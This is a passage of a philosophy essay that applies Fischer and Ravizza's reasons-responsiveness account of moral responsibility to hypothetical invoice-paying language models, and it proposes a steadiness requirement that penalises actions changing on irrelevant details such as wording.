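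Tony is therefore weakly reactive, and he seems regularly receptive, because the theory allows some mistakes. But he could not have recognized the reason he had, so it seems unfair to hold him responsible for this slap. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such an odd exception makes the whole pattern impossible to understand. Todd and Tognazzini answer that Tony then wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain counts against it.

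A model could have a similar blind spot. Suppose a quirk of training leaves the invoice model unable to recognize a wrong bank account when the invoice comes from one supplier. An interviewer who asks about a hundred suppliers, including that one, will get 99 good answers. If that pattern of answers is regular enough, the model counts as receptive even when it pays a thief posing as the hundredth supplier; otherwise, it counts as unreceptive even when it handles invoices from the other 99.

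Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. The simplest is to say that receptivity, like reactivity, is all of a piece, so that anyone who can recognize some sufficient reasons can recognize them all. That would make an agent like Tony impossible. But people seem to have blind spots, and many critics already reject the same claim about reactivity.

A milder repair limits the claim to reasons of the same type. If a friend admits he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but says he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would suspect he was stubborn or dishonest. Todd and Tognazzini find this limited claim plausible, but it doesn't solve the problem, because Tony could be blind to everyone's pain and sensitive to every other type of reason. It also seems risky to assume about language models, which can fail one version of a simple puzzle and solve a close variant.

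They prefer to also require that the agent be receptive to the *actual* reason, meaning that in at least one scenario the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present and the agent recognizes it. Tony fails this requirement when he slaps his special victim but meets it when he slaps Jessica. The invoice model fails it for the hundredth supplier but meets it for the rest.

The new requirement works well for a fixed blind spot but badly for erratic recognition. A model that notices a wrong account only under some wordings satisfies it as long as even one of those wordings is possible, so a single scenario is again enough. The critic could then repeat much of the triviality argument about recognition. Only the demand for an understandable pattern would exclude such a model.

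### Which erratic models pass

The table applies the original theory, without Todd and Tognazzini's repair, to four invoice models.

| Model | Regularly receptive | Weakly reactive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizes wrong accounts only under some wordings, and then refuses because of them | No | Yes |
| Recognizes wrong accounts from every supplier but one, and refuses because of them | Probably | Yes |
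| Recognizes every wrong account, but withholds payments almost at random, with a slight influence from the account | Yes | Yes |
| Recognizes every wrong account, but withholds payments entirely at random | Yes | No |

Receptivity clearly excludes only the model whose recognition depends on the wording. It cannot exclude a model that recognizes every wrong account, however erratically that model pays. The stricter version of weak reactivity, which requires the agent's reaction to belong to an understandable pattern of recognition, doesn't exclude such a model either. When the third model refuses to pay because the account is wrong, its reason fits the pattern. Excluding it would take a stronger requirement on reactivity itself.

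The third kind of model may also be the most common. Snoswell and colleagues argue that current models understand morality far better than they act on it. If that is right, better training in recognizing reasons will help more models pass the interview without making their actions any steadier.

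## Stronger reactivity requirements compared

Most proposals for strengthening Fischer and Ravizza's reactivity condition aim to exclude Fred, the agoraphobe who would leave his house only if it were on fire, because he changes his behavior too rarely. A requirement that excludes Fred may fail to exclude, or may even favor, a model that changes its behavior too often, such as one that recognizes every wrong bank account but withholds payments almost at random.

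### Four agents and twenty scenarios

To compare the proposals on the same cases, suppose that each of four agents faces twenty possible scenarios, with the same mechanism at work throughout. Ten scenarios contain a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the other ten contain only an irrelevant change, such as different wording.

The comparison covers four agents. Two are people, Fred and Thomas. Coates and Swenson contrast Thomas with Marcia, who is depressed. Like her, he promised to collect a friend from the airport and stayed home, but only because one of his favorite movies was on and he didn't feel like going. The other two agents are language models that pay invoices, one erratic and one fairly steady. All the numbers are invented.

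| Agent | Does otherwise, with a sufficient reason | Does otherwise, with only an irrelevant change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fred | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Thomas | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Erratic model | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Steady model | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

For the models, doing otherwise means withholding a payment. Fred and Thomas actually ignored a good reason to leave home, so in the scenarios without a reason, there is no wedding that day or the friend has already found a ride. We also assume that these twenty scenarios are the only ones that matter, so the numbers don't depend on which scenarios happened to be chosen.

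The erratic model's invoices come in ten pairs with the same wording, and one invoice in each pair has a wrong bank account. The model withholds both payments in six pairs, only the bad one in two pairs, and only the good one in the remaining two. In the two pairs where it withholds only the bad payment, the wrong account changes its decision, and we can suppose that the model recognizes the mismatch and withholds because of it. It is therefore weakly reactive, even on a strict reading of "for that reason". In the two pairs where it withholds only the good payment, the wrong account leads it to pay instead, so it withholds eight good payments and eight bad ones in total.

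### More reactions, or reactions to weaker reasons

McKenna makes the most modest proposal, which he calls "weaker reactivity" even though it is stronger than weak reactivity. As Coates and Swenson describe it, the agent must react in more than one scenario, but the reactions needn't form a pattern as broad as the one Fischer and Ravizza require for recognizing reasons.

This excludes Fred, who reacts only once. The erratic model passes because it has two real reactions. McKenna could require three reactions, but an observer who sees only which payments the erratic model withholds will count eight, as many as for the steady model. If we count changes of action, no minimum can exclude the erratic model without also excluding the steady one. A minimum of seven would exclude Thomas and keep the erratic model.

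Requiring a higher count of reactions doesn't help here, just as it didn't help with McKenna's Edwina, who decides whether to help a man based on a Yankees cap. Thirty such triggers would make her more responsive to her surroundings but not to reasons. The erratic model's actions depend on word order in a similar way, although it recognizes reasons perfectly well and the perverse pattern appears only in what it does.

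McKenna also reports that Mele, in conversation, raised the difficulty of specifying how much weaker the reactivity requirement should be than the receptivity requirement. Fischer and Ravizza need to specify this because they want conditions that are sufficient as well as necessary for guidance control. McKenna suggests making the reactivity requirement strong enough to answer the objections, and he points out that it could still be weaker than the receptivity requirement. This preserves the theory's structure but leaves the size of the difference unspecified.

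Another reply to Mele distinguishes weakly sufficient reasons from strongly sufficient ones. One natural way to distinguish them is by how much a reason outweighs its rivals. A daughter's wedding is enough to justify leaving the house, while a fire in the living room makes staying absurd. If reactivity required a reaction to at least one weakly sufficient reason, Fred would fail. Marcia might fail too, if only a fire or a million dollars could get her off the couch, although Coates and Swenson think she is responsible to some degree. The erratic model would pass easily, because the strength of a reason has little effect on what the model does. It is about as likely to withhold a payment over a small discrepancy as over an obvious theft.

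*Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012) defends the general approach of Fischer and Ravizza but argues that responsibility requires "regular reasons-responsiveness", which is far more control than they ask for. If this means reacting to reasons in an understandable pattern, as well as recognizing them in one, the erratic model would fail, because its two real reactions form no such pattern. Showing this would require separating those two reactions from the six payments the model would have withheld anyway.

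But regular reactivity still covers only scenarios in which a sufficient reason exists. A model could withhold every payment to a wrong account, always because of the account, and also withhold eight in ten good payments because of their wording. Its reactions to wrong accounts would be perfectly regular, and its false alarms wouldn't count against it because the requirement doesn't cover good invoices.

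Regular reactivity would also excuse some people whom Fischer wanted to hold responsible. One example is a swindler who has robbed pensioners for years, knows that it is wrong, and would stop only with a police officer standing beside him. He belongs in the same row of the table as Fred, with one reaction in ten scenarios and no irrelevant changes, so any rule that excludes Fred by counting his reactions excludes the swindler too. Counting reactions misses the difference between them, which is presumably that Fred's fear works against his own judgment about what matters, while the swindler simply prefers the money.

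### The nearest scenario in which the agent reacts

For Coates and Swenson, an agent's degree of reactivity depends on how closely the actual world resembles the nearest possible world in which the same mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason to do otherwise, not on how many such worlds there are. The closer the nearest such world is, the more responsible the agent is, and the more blameworthy if the action was wrong.

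Marcia and Thomas are both weakly reactive, but Marcia's depression means that she wouldn't feel like doing anything across a wide range of scenarios. The nearest one in which she gets up contains a fire or an enormous prize. For Thomas, slightly less laziness or a different television schedule would have been enough. We naturally say that it was harder for Marcia to keep her promise, and Coates and Swenson analyze this difficulty as distance between possible worlds.

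Nearness has an advantage over a minimum number of reactions because it allows Marcia to be responsible but less so than Thomas. It also fits Fischer's later idea of "spheres of responsiveness". But it unfairly favors the erratic model.

Coates and Swenson say that two worlds are close if the differences between them are minor, trivial or few, such as a single blade of grass on a lawn. Moving the word "please" to the end of a request is a change of about that size. If an agent does otherwise after changes this small, there will usually be a very near world in which it does otherwise while a sufficient reason happens to be present.

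We can check this on the table by ranking the ten scenarios with a sufficient reason from nearest to farthest. Suppose the steady model misses the two subtlest wrong accounts, and these are the nearest scenarios because they differ least from a good invoice. Its nearest reaction is then in the third-nearest scenario. The erratic model also pays two of its ten bad invoices, but which two is random. There are 45 ways to choose two scenarios out of ten, so the chance that it pays exactly the nearest two is 1 in 45. It therefore has about a 98 percent chance of withholding payment in a nearer scenario than the steady model does.

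Coates and Swenson could reply that only real reactions count. If the erratic model's two real reactions also fall at random among the ten scenarios, the chance that at least one is in the nearest two is 17 in 45, or about 38 percent. This strict reading makes the result less absurd, but the erratic model still has a fair chance of counting as more reactive than the steady one.

The rest of their theory does not correct this. They add that responsibility also depends on how well an agent recognizes reasons. In their example, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each just robbed a convenience store. Both would have held back if they had noticed the security cameras, so they are about equally reactive, but Alexandra is less responsible because her grasp of moral reasons is less mature. A young child's erratic conduct may well go with poor recognition of reasons, but the erratic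 model recognizes every wrong account, so it would do well on both recognition and reactivity.

In *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, an essay on the legal philosopher Michael Moore, Kaiserman (2023) objects to nearness on other grounds. In Kaiserman's example, Alan gives in to temptation and eats a slice of cake. Becky has poisoned the cake, regrets it, and comes very close to telling him. If she had told him, he wouldn't have eaten it. Her near-confession brings the world in which Alan leaves the cake much closer, but it makes no difference to how well he could have kept to his diet.

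Kaiserman aims this example at remarks by Moore, and Coates and Swenson could reply to it. In a note on Frankfurt cases, they say that facts causally isolated from the agent's act don't affect the relevant kind of similarity, and Becky's hesitation may be such a fact. This reply doesn't work for the erratic model, because the wording of a request is part of the input from which the model computes its answer and so isn't causally isolated from it.

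A further problem with plain distance is that someone may act otherwise only in remote worlds because nothing nearby gives her any cause to. A person who just loves cake isn't less able to refuse it for that reason. Kaiserman therefore suggests a ratio, which he traces to a repair he had proposed for Coates and Swenson's view. Applied to freedom of action, it comes to this:

degree = (distance to the nearest world where she chooses otherwise) ÷ (distance to the nearest world where she chooses otherwise and does so)

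This fraction is the inverse of the one Kaiserman states, but only this version has the values he describes. It equals 1 when the agent would have done otherwise if she had so chosen, and it approaches 0 as the world in which she carries out her choice becomes more remote.

The simplest version for reactivity replaces "chooses otherwise" with "has a sufficient reason to do otherwise". This works for a model that has correctly paid a good invoice. If the nearest bad invoice is at distance 4 and the steady model first reacts at distance 6, its degree is 4/6, or about 0.67. The erratic model may well withhold payment at distance 4, which would give it the maximum degree of 1. But this version fails for people who ignored a reason they actually had. Thomas's promise was already a sufficient reason to go, so the nearest world with such a reason is the actual one, at distance 0, and his degree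 is 0. Marcia's is also 0.

Kaiserman also notes that reactivity can be a matter of degree without depending on distance. We could instead measure the fraction of nearby scenarios with a sufficient reason in which the agent reacts. If we count changes of action, Fred scores 0.1, Thomas 0.6, and both models 0.8, so the erratic model no longer ranks above the other model but ties with it.

### A record of actual behavior

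All these proposals rely on merely possible scenarios. Another way to strengthen the condition is to require that the mechanism respond to reasons sufficiently often in the actual world over a period of time. Part of the appeal is moral. If someone has never done the right thing in situations like this, it may seem unfair to blame him because he does it in some other possible world.

Fred's record would count against him, because he has stayed inside for ten years despite good reasons to leave. A record would also be easy to compile for a model that pays invoices, because the company keeps logs. Suppose 5,000 invoices arrive in a year and 10 of them list the wrong account. The erratic model withholds 8 of the 10 bad payments and about 3,990 of the 4,990 good ones, and the company could tell from supplier complaints alone that something was wrong.

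But if the standard only requires the mechanism to respond to sufficient reasons often enough, 8 out of 10 is a good record. The evidence of erratic behavior is in the other 4,990 invoices, which the standard does not cover.

Relying on a record over time also raises problems. Someone who commits a serious wrong at her first opportunity has no record yet, and it would be strange if her responsibility depended on how she behaved in later years. A record also reflects the opportunities a person happened to have. For language models, it is also unclear what belongs in the record, since a company may run a hundred copies at once and replace the model every few months. There is also less need for a record with models, because anyone with access can test some of the other scenarios that Fischer and Ravizza could only imagine. A researcher can't put Thomas back on his couch on the same afternoon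 with a different movie on, but she can give a model the same invoice a thousand times and change one detail at a time.

### Steadiness as a gap between two rates

The erratic model is unsteady, meaning that it changes its action when no relevant reason has changed. None of the proposals so far counts this against it. Steadiness alone is no sign of responsiveness, since Fred and a program that pays every invoice are both perfectly steady. It has to be combined with some requirement on how the agent behaves when a reason does exist.

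The simplest way to combine the table's two columns is to subtract one from the other. Let R be the share of scenarios with a sufficient reason in which the agent does otherwise, and let N be the share of scenarios with no such reason in which it does otherwise. Under the steadiness requirement, R − N must be large enough. The difference is 10 percentage points for Fred, 50 for Thomas, 0 for the erratic model and 70 for the steady one. Medical researchers rate diagnostic tests in the same way using Youden's index, which is the share of sick people a test rightly flags minus the share of healthy people it wrongly flags.

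This measure works well for the simple machines that caused problems for a count of changes. A coin-flipper that refuses half of all invoices and a program that refuses everything both have a gap of 0. The model that ignores bank accounts also has a gap of 0 at every temperature, because raising the temperature increases R and N equally. An operator can therefore no longer make it count as responsive by changing that setting.

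The gap should be a difference, not a ratio. Fred does otherwise once with a reason and never without one, so dividing R by N would give him an infinite score. But different patterns of behavior can produce the same difference. An agent that always reacts to reasons but also changes half the time without one has a gap of 50 points. An agent that never changes without a reason but misses half the reasons has the same gap, as does Thomas. It isn't obvious that all three have equal control over what they do.

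For this reason, Fischer and Ravizza might prefer to keep R and N separate. They could leave weak reactivity unchanged and add a cap on irrelevant changes, for example no more than two in ten. The table below applies the main proposals to observable changes of action, with the cap in the second-to-last row.

| Requirement | Fred | Thomas | Erratic model | Steady model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
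| At least one change with a reason | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| More than one change with a reason | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Change with a weakly sufficient reason | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Change in most scenarios with a reason | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At least one change with a reason, and at most two in ten without | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
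| Gap of at least 30 points | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The cap is the smallest change that excludes the erratic model, and it is consistent with Fischer and Ravizza's verdict that Fred is responsible. It also preserves their reason for requiring so little reactivity. The book thief ignores a good reason not to steal, but irrelevant facts, such as its being Tuesday, don't lead him to put books back, so he remains responsible under the cap. Fischer says that recognizing reasons requires more structure than reacting to them, "or perhaps a different 'profile'". A cap would add a little structure to reactivity without requiring anyone to act on more reasons.

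The gap is more demanding than the cap, because adopting it also means accepting Mele's objection. Someone who wants to exclude erratic models but has no firm view about Fred should choose the cap.

Measuring steadiness by distance, as Coates and Swenson measure reactivity, would repeat the original mistake in reverse by letting one scenario decide the matter. An agent's steadiness would depend on how far away the nearest scenario is in which it does otherwise for no reason, so a single unlucky wording very close to the actual one would make an otherwise excellent model count as unsteady.

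### Causes that are not reasons

None of the proposals for strengthening reactivity requires steadiness, so it is best to treat that requirement as a possibility to be tested. The closest is Kaiserman's contribution account of degrees of responsibility. He thinks that an agent's responsibility depends on what actually caused the action, and that several causes can contribute in different amounts. An action is fully the agent's responsibility if the right sort of causes brought it about entirely, and partly so if other things also contributed.

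To specify the right sort of causes, Kaiserman draws on Carolina Sartorio's causal account of sensitivity to reasons. Alan and Betty each eat a slice of cake because they want some. If the cake had been poisoned, Alan wouldn't have eaten it, but Betty would have, because she can't integrate reasons about food with her other reasons. They seem to differ in responsibility even though they ate for the same reason. Sartorio explains this difference by counting absences as causes. Alan ate the cake partly because nobody had poisoned it and nobody was threatening him, but these absences didn't contribute to Betty's eating hers. Kaiserman concludes that people are responsible for an action to the extent that reasons for it, and absences of reasons against it, caused it.

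A steady model pays a good invoice partly because the invoice has no wrong account on it. The erratic model pays partly because of the order of the words, and the lack of a wrong account has little or no influence.

Kaiserman considers a very similar case. A child resists eating a marshmallow now to get two later, which is what she most wants. But her decision also depends on the time of day, the lack of distractions and the color of the marshmallow, and without these lucky features she would give in. Kaiserman allows that she is only partly responsible and deserves only partial credit. She does what she has most reason to do, but she is only partly sensitive to her reasons.

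Coates and Swenson hold that Thomas is *more* responsible for staying home because a different television schedule would have been enough to get him to the airport, whereas Kaiserman holds that the child is *less* responsible for holding out because her doing so depended on the color of a marshmallow. The two views aren't quite contradictory. A good movie is some reason to stay on the couch, so removing it changes the balance of reasons, while the color of a marshmallow is no reason to hold out. But Coates and Swenson also mention how lazy Thomas was feeling, which looks more like the marshmallow's color than like a reason. Here Kaiserman's view seems better suited to erratic models, because dependence on something irrelevant should not improve an agent's standing.

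Kaiserman's view differs from the steadiness requirement because it applies to one action at a time. The erratic model may sometimes pay an invoice that it would have paid under any wording. Kaiserman holds that the causes of an effect are jointly sufficient for it and that none is redundant, so the wording needn't be among the causes of that payment, even though the model processed every word. The model might then be fully responsible for the payment in his sense, but its behavior on other occasions would still count against it under the steadiness requirement.

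Kaiserman argues that this is the right result, using the example of Alan, who has a serious compulsive disorder that plays no part in his eating the cake. Alan eats it for his own reasons, but if he had badly wanted not to, the disorder would have taken effect and made him eat it anyway. Kaiserman thinks that Alan is fully responsible, because a disorder that played no part in what he did can't excuse him. A defender of erratic models could say the same about a sensitivity to word order that had no effect on this occasion.

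Fischer and Ravizza would answer by asking which mechanism produced the action. If it was ordinary deliberation, and the disorder is a separate process that played no part, they can set the disorder aside, as they do with Frankfurt's intervener. A model's sensitivity to wording is harder to set aside, because the same computation that weighs the bank account also processes the word order, and interference with the account's influence is part of how that computation works. This is a good reason to look beyond the single payment, but whether it is decisive depends on how finely we divide mechanisms.

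### What steadiness would cost

The most serious objection is that people who act on whims are often to blame for doing so. Suppose a manager approves or refuses requests for leave according to his mood. He refuses a man who wants to visit his dying father and approves someone's trip to a trade fair, and on another day he does the opposite. His gap is close to zero. If responsibility required steadiness, he wouldn't be responsible for these decisions, but his staff resent him for his caprice. A steadiness requirement would excuse people because they don't care enough to be consistent, much as the strong condition would have excused the book thief.

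The best reply is that the manager could be steady if he had a reason to be. If his own boss threatened to fire him, he would start reading the requests. So we should measure the gap in scenarios where the agent has a sufficient reason to take care. The manager then passes and is responsible for his whims. A model would fail if it stayed erratic when the stakes were high and it had been told to ignore irrelevant details. This could happen in practice, since Shaw and colleagues found that telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce its effect.

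This version seems better than the plain gap, although it is more complicated. It treats steadiness as something an agent can achieve for a reason rather than a habit it must always display. It must also require a rate of success, because the critic could otherwise revive the triviality argument by finding a single run that looks careful.

Ordinary people are also unsteady, as the survey tests by Chidichimo and colleagues showed. Those questions often had no clearly right answer, so people may well be steadier about paying invoices. Still, a requirement that allowed no irrelevant changes would excuse nearly everyone, and most or all language models.

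A related problem, which the philosopher Chandra Sripada calls the fallibility paradox, concerns extremely reliable agents. Someone performs a demanding mental task over a long series of trials and is wholly committed to doing her best. The processes behind her actions are so reliable that she counts as responsive to reasons on every trial. Being human, she will still make occasional mistakes. A theory based on responsiveness seems to imply that she is responsible for those mistakes, although she can't avoid making a few.

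Suppose she has a 99.5 percent chance of getting each trial right. Over 1,000 trials she should expect five errors, and her chance of making none is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7 percent. Requiring steadiness doesn't help, because her gap is about 99 points. If anything, it makes the problem worse, since she counts as an excellent agent under the requirement and is therefore responsible, according to the theory, for slips she tried as hard as she could to avoid.

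The steady model is in the same position when it withholds one good payment in ten because of the wording. Its mechanism passes the test, so on a theory like Fischer and Ravizza's, nothing about its responsiveness excuses that refusal. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a different mechanism caused the slip, but that would be as hard to justify as their treatment of Brown's refusal of the drug. They could also say that the agent is responsible for a slip but not blameworthy, as they do about Fred. Kaiserman's view handles slips more naturally, because a cause that isn't a reason reduces responsibility for that one action and doesn't affect responsibility for the others. The paradox is therefore a reason to doubt that any property of a mechanism, including steadiness, could determine responsibility for each thing the mechanism does.

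Steadiness also depends on which scenarios we include. The table assumed that only twenty matter, but the possible invoices and wordings are endless. If we add 90 scenarios with changes so slight that even the erratic model ignores them, it does otherwise in only 8 of the 100 scenarios that give it no reason to, and its gap rises from 0 to 72 points. Similarly, a tester who varies the weather, the time and the man's shoes but never his cap will conclude that Edwina is perfectly steady. So a tester has to weight the scenarios by some standard, such as how often they come up in the agent's work, and search for the irrelevant details most likely to affect what the agent does.

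Finally, any threshold needs a justification. There is no special reason to choose thirty points, and requiring only some gap would exclude very little, since even Model A, from the earlier example of the stolen account, had a gap of 4 points. A natural benchmark is the performance of adults whom we already hold responsible, on the same task and with the same reasons to be careful. If competent clerks withhold one good payment in fifty because of how the request is worded, a model that does so no more often is at least as steady as they are. This benchmark doesn't require more of models than of people. But it depends on how distractible people are, so a model could come to meet it without improving if the clerks got worse.
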